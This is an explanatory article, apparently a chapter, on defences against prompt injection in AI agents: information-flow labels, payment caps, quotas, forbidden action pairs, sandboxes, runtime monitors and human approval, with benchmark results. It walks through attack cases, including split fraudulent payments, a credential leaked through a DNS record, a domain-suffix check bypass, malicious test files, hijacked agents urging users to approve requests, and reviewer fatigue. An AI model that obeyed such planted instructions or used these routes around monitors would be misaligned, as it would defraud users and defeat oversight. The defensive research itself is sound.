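FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the planning model choose each step after seeing some of the results of earlier steps. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. It can also have an isolated model answer a question about the contents, with the answer restricted to a fixed form such as yes or no.

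Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The isolated model reads the emails and answers yes or no, which the planner sees. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the meeting details into a separate variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool. A planted instruction can change the yes-or-no answer, but that single bit is too small to carry an instruction. The planted instruction may also change the meeting details.

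Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The completion rates below are averages across the benchmark's four work settings, measured without attacks. The attack counts include corrections the researchers made after checking the benchmark's scoring.

| Agent | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Off | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | On | 0 | 42% |
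| FIDES | Off | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 50% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same policies. However, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no protection. With the stronger model o1, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent doubled to 16 points. Both models are now old, so protection might reduce completion less with a current one.

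Many of the failures were by design. Several banking tasks involve opening a file and following the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to block. The company would have to make an exception before Ana's assistant could pay a bill.

The last row shows zero because Costa and colleagues corrected AgentDojo's score. AgentDojo counted three attacks as successful against FIDES with its policies on, but they judged that none really was. They make such corrections when, for example, an attack alters text without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything. That definition is sensible for a study of information flow, but it leaves false summaries out of the count. They acknowledge elsewhere that a planted instruction could make FIDES send an empty summary.

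The test didn't measure labelling errors, because the researchers marked every field used in the benchmark's attacks as untrusted. FIDES can also leak a little information through its choice of calls. If the assistant opens a particular supplier's page only when a confidential file mentions that supplier, whoever runs the site can infer from a visit that the file mentions the supplier.

### Small payments and forbidden combinations

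Suppose Ana asks her assistant to pay a supplier's open invoices, and her company limits each payment to $200. The supplier plants text that leads the assistant to make twelve payments of $150, a total of $1,800, for work the supplier never did. The supplier's account is genuine and every payment is under the limit, so a check applied to each call separately allows them all.

A cumulative cap prevents this by keeping a running total. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the rule for a payment of value *v* under a cap *c*:

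spent + v ≤ c

With a cap of $1,000 per supplier per day, the checks would go like this:

| Payment | Already spent | Total if allowed | $200 limit per payment | $1,000 daily cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $0 | $150 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 6th | $750 | $900 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 7th | $900 | $1,050 | Allowed | Refused |

With the cap, the company loses $900 instead of $1,800. The cap doesn't identify fraudulent payments, so the company should set it at a loss it could absorb. An attacker can also start again after midnight or spread the payments over several suppliers. A weekly cap and a cap across all suppliers would help limit these losses.

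In *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), the running total is a quota, the number of uses an agent has left. The main example is an agent that may send the public part of a report to Alice once. If the mail service stops responding halfway through, the agent can't know whether Alice got the report. Agenra therefore deducts the use before it makes the call and doesn't return it after a failure. Alice may not get the report, but a hijacked agent can't use a string of apparent failures to send it repeatedly.

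Some combinations of permitted calls are dangerous even if each call happens only once. An agent that can read from several sources and send data to several places has many ways to leak it, and an attacker can disguise the steps. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *AGATE*, describe a maintenance guide that directs an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a DNS record, part of the public directory of internet addresses. The value is a server's credential, and whoever controls the domain can read it. Their system looks for copied fragments of protected data in outgoing calls, but in one of their tests it missed a value that had been rewritten.

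*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a policy that forbids certain pairs of action types in the same session, such as reading a confidential file and sending an external message. Once the assistant has read the file, software outside the model blocks the message, without having to recognise the data in it. An attacker might avoid a forbidden pair by adding a step, perhaps copying the file into a shared document and then sending it internally, so the policy can also forbid longer sequences. The system also sets budgets, for example for irreversible actions. A helper agent inherits the amount its parent has already used, so delegating work doesn't reset the count.

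Muruaga first tested these rules on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks. The system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but when he removed one pair from the policy, 39.9% of them succeeded. Of the 510 attacks meant to do direct harm, 60.4% succeeded even with the full policy in place, because a single permitted action was enough to do the harm.

For a second test, he inserted the attacker's call into AgentDojo runs right after the agent's first legitimate call, so the result didn't depend on whether the attack would have fooled the model. Across 609 pairings of a task with an attack, data theft fell to zero. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that tampered with records or settings. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 12 created calendar events, which the policy couldn't distinguish from the write operations that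 the user's task required.

The agent completed 13.9 percentage points fewer tasks under these rules, or 8.6 points fewer when a simulated person approved high-impact actions. Muruaga wrote the policies for each benchmark, and someone else's first attempt at writing them might miss more pairs.

The rules have two gaps that would matter to Ana. If she asks her assistant to summarise a confidential contract and email it to an outside lawyer, her task needs the pair of actions the rules forbid. Muruaga's system can waive the ban when the declared task includes both actions, but a hijacked agent can then use the same combination. The history also covers only one session, and in Muruaga's tests an attack succeeded by reading the data in one session and sending it in another.

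### What a permitted command sets off

In CapScope's example of the failing login tests, one agent is allowed to run pytest, which executes the project's test files as ordinary code with whatever access the agent's process has on that machine. A test edited by an attacker could read a stored password and send it to a server. The model never outputs a call for either step, so a check on tool calls can't block them. Zhang and colleagues also note that a check at the tool can examine the proposed call but not the effects of the processes that call starts.

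The usual defense is a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the operating system limits what a program, and everything it starts, can reach. To run tests safely, a company might give the sandbox a disposable copy of the project, no credentials, no network connection, and a time limit. The malicious test still runs, but there is no password in the sandbox for it to read and no connection for sending one out.

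How well a sandbox works depends on what it shares with the outside. One around Cline's sorting agent would have helped little if the agent could still reach the shared store of temporary files. Network access is a common compromise, because many projects have to download other people's packages before their tests can run. The company can restrict the connection to a few addresses, but each one may still be a way to get data out.

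The results also have to leave the sandbox. The test output goes into the agent's context and may contain planted instructions, like the forged note about a signing key. Any source code the agent has changed will eventually run somewhere else, perhaps on the company's live servers with real credentials, so somebody should review the changes first.

### When the policy is wrong

Tran-Truong and colleagues showed with DelegateGuard that one extra address in a grant can let most attacks through. A harmless-looking change to a good policy can also make it fail.

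Shivakumar and colleagues give an example in which an agent may delete file A once and file B once. Its first permission covers one deletion of B, its second covers one deletion of A, and the software uses the first permission that fits. Somebody then widens the first permission to cover one deletion of either file. If the agent now deletes A, it uses up the widened permission. It can then no longer delete B, which was a legitimate task, but it can delete A a second time, which nobody wanted.

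Agenra can check some policy changes before they take effect by looking for a proof that every sequence of calls that worked under the old policy still works under the new one. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 test changes, and Agenra approved all 21 that preserved existing work and none of the 30 that didn't. But approval doesn't mean that the new policy is safe. Raising the report's quota from one email to two would pass the check, but it would also let a hijacked agent send a second email.

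Even a correct policy can fail if the software enforces it badly. Aljumaily and colleagues wrote four monitors (programs that check each call before it runs) and counted how many of 33 working attacks each one would admit. A list of permitted tools admitted 27. Simple checks on the arguments admitted 18, and more careful checks admitted six. A monitor that tied permissions to the task and restricted the flow of confidential data admitted one.

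The attacks that passed the simple checks but failed the careful ones used small tricks in the tool calls' arguments. For example, a check that only tests whether a domain ends in "northgate.com" would accept "fake-northgate.com".

### A model that always obeys the attacker

Aljumaily and colleagues then simulated a worst case with 13 tasks and 12 tools, in which a fully compromised model always obeys the attacker, tries every attack in their collection, and floods the human reviewer with approval requests. They scored each attack by the most serious unauthorised action that ran, from 0 for none to 10 for leaking confidential data, and counted scores of 8 or higher as severe.

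Some defences use taint tracking, which marks a session once the agent has read untrusted content. In a marked session, a person must approve even fairly minor actions, such as writing a file.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Severe actions | Mean harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| Warnings in the prompt and an attack detector | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| List of permitted tools | 92% | 62% | 7.08 |
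| Careful argument checks | 62% | 8% | 2.92 |
| Permissions tied to the task | 23% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Task permissions, human approval and taint tracking | 9% | 0% | 0.26 |
| Human approval and taint tracking alone | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |

The warnings and the detector fail because the model is assumed to always obey the attacker, and so to ignore them. The best argument for the monitors is that they don't depend on the model. But the strongest monitor's permissions matched the researchers' definition of an authorised action, which partly accounts for its good score.

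The 23% consists of permitted actions with bad contents, such as a false report or an email to the right person with a phishing link. Its harm score of 0.69 is less reassuring than it looks, because the score depends on the tool used, whatever the contents. Any false report scores 3, whether it gets a colleague's name wrong or hides a dangerous fault.

The researchers also ran the monitors with two real models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, in 156 attacks per model and defence. With the strongest monitor, the smaller model proposed the attacker's action in 64% of attacks and the larger in 84%. The monitor let through 1.3% of all attacks on the smaller model and 7.7% on the larger. All 14 attacks that got through came from a single task, in which the agent has to write a report on a pressure reading and the attacker wants the report to be false. The scoring counted only reports containing the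 attacker's exact phrase, so it may have missed false reports that were worded differently.

Adding a prompt defence and a detector brought both rates to zero. The detector looks for planted instructions in what the agent reads and doesn't check whether the report is true. With these additions, the smaller model completed 44% of ordinary tasks, down from 71% without them. The tests used small models and a fixed set of attacks, so the zero rates are weak evidence of how well the defences would work against an attacker who adapts to the detector.

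### Drafts, approvals and tired reviewers

A company can let the assistant prepare an email or a payment but leave the final step to a person. This is often called draft-then-commit, and it suits actions that are hard to undo. Muruaga scores each action for irreversibility, reach and data sensitivity, and requires a person's approval when the weighted total passes a threshold.

The approval has to apply to one exact draft, or a hijacked agent could show Ana a harmless email and send a different one. Agenra cancels the approval if anyone edits the summary or the agent regenerates it, even if the new summary is identical. Each approval works only once. In *AGATE*, changing the recipient or amount triggers a new request.

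A hijacked agent can keep making harmful requests until a human reviewer mistakenly approves one. If a reviewer catches 90% of bad requests and judges each one independently, the chance of approving at least one is 10% after one bad request, 65% after ten and 93% after 25. Aljumaily and colleagues also assume that the reviewer's accuracy falls by 7% with each earlier request, and falls further if ordinary work produces many requests. In their simulation, a reviewer without a monitor eventually approved a severe action every time. Limiting the agent to two requests per task reduced the rate to 37.4%, and limiting it to one reduced the rate to 17.3%.

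Those percentages depend on an invented reviewer, but Aljumaily and colleagues cite a qualitative study of real security analysts, who described burnout and the burden of checking alarms. When Zhang and colleagues tested their system on 11 harmless file-processing jobs, it raised false alarms in six of them, refusing something in each.

In the simulation, asking a person to approve only the most dangerous actions added no protection beyond the strongest monitor, which already blocked them all. Human review helped when it covered minor actions taken after the agent had read untrusted text, which required roughly one approval request for every two ordinary tasks. This seems the right use of a person's attention, because the monitor can block a forbidden payment but cannot determine whether an email is honest.

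Ana may be able to judge that, depending on what is wrong with the draft. She would recognise a passage from her own notes, but a false account number looks much like a real one. To catch it, she would have to check the company's records or open the supplier's page, and she gave the assistant the job to avoid reading that page. The assistant may not help, since most of the hijacked agents in Hossen's blocked runs advised the user to approve the attacker's request.

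### What a runtime monitor cannot decide

Ray works out which policies a monitor can enforce if it has to allow or block each action before it happens. Any violation of the policy must become definite at a particular action, and the monitor must be able to recognise that action from what has happened so far. A payment cap meets both conditions, as does a rule that the assistant sends nothing after Ana withdraws its access.

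A monitor that can only allow or block calls can't enforce a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. When the agent proposes a payment, the monitor can't know whether a confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment, the agent may never send the confirmation, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that was going to follow the rule.

CaMeL's design can partly avoid this problem because the whole program exists before any of it runs. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks every path through the program and can reject the program if any path makes a payment without a later confirmation. It then gives the planning model an example of what went wrong so the model can try again. Even if a program passes this check, the confirmation could still fail when the program runs.

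Rules that depend on the meaning of content are harder to enforce. Ray's example is a rule against emailing personal information to anyone outside an approved list. Software can check the list exactly, but deciding whether a message contains personal information takes a judge that makes mistakes, such as another model. A stricter judge misses fewer violations but blocks more legitimate emails. Ray shows that the information available to the judge determines the best possible trade-off between these two errors.

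A judge's error rates in tests may also differ from those in real use. An attacker can reword the message to get past the judge, and an agent whose call has been blocked may try something the tests didn't cover.

No control described here detects a false but well-formed summary. Labels can show that the text came from the supplier's page, but that is the page Ana wanted summarized. A cap limits only the number of emails, and a sandbox has no effect on their content. A person approving the email could notice the falsehood, but only if they know the facts or look them up.

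A second model could compare the summary with the page and might notice a claim that appears only in hidden text. But the second model would have to read the planted instructions, and it could be fooled too. If the supplier puts the false claim visibly on its page, even a perfect summary will repeat it.
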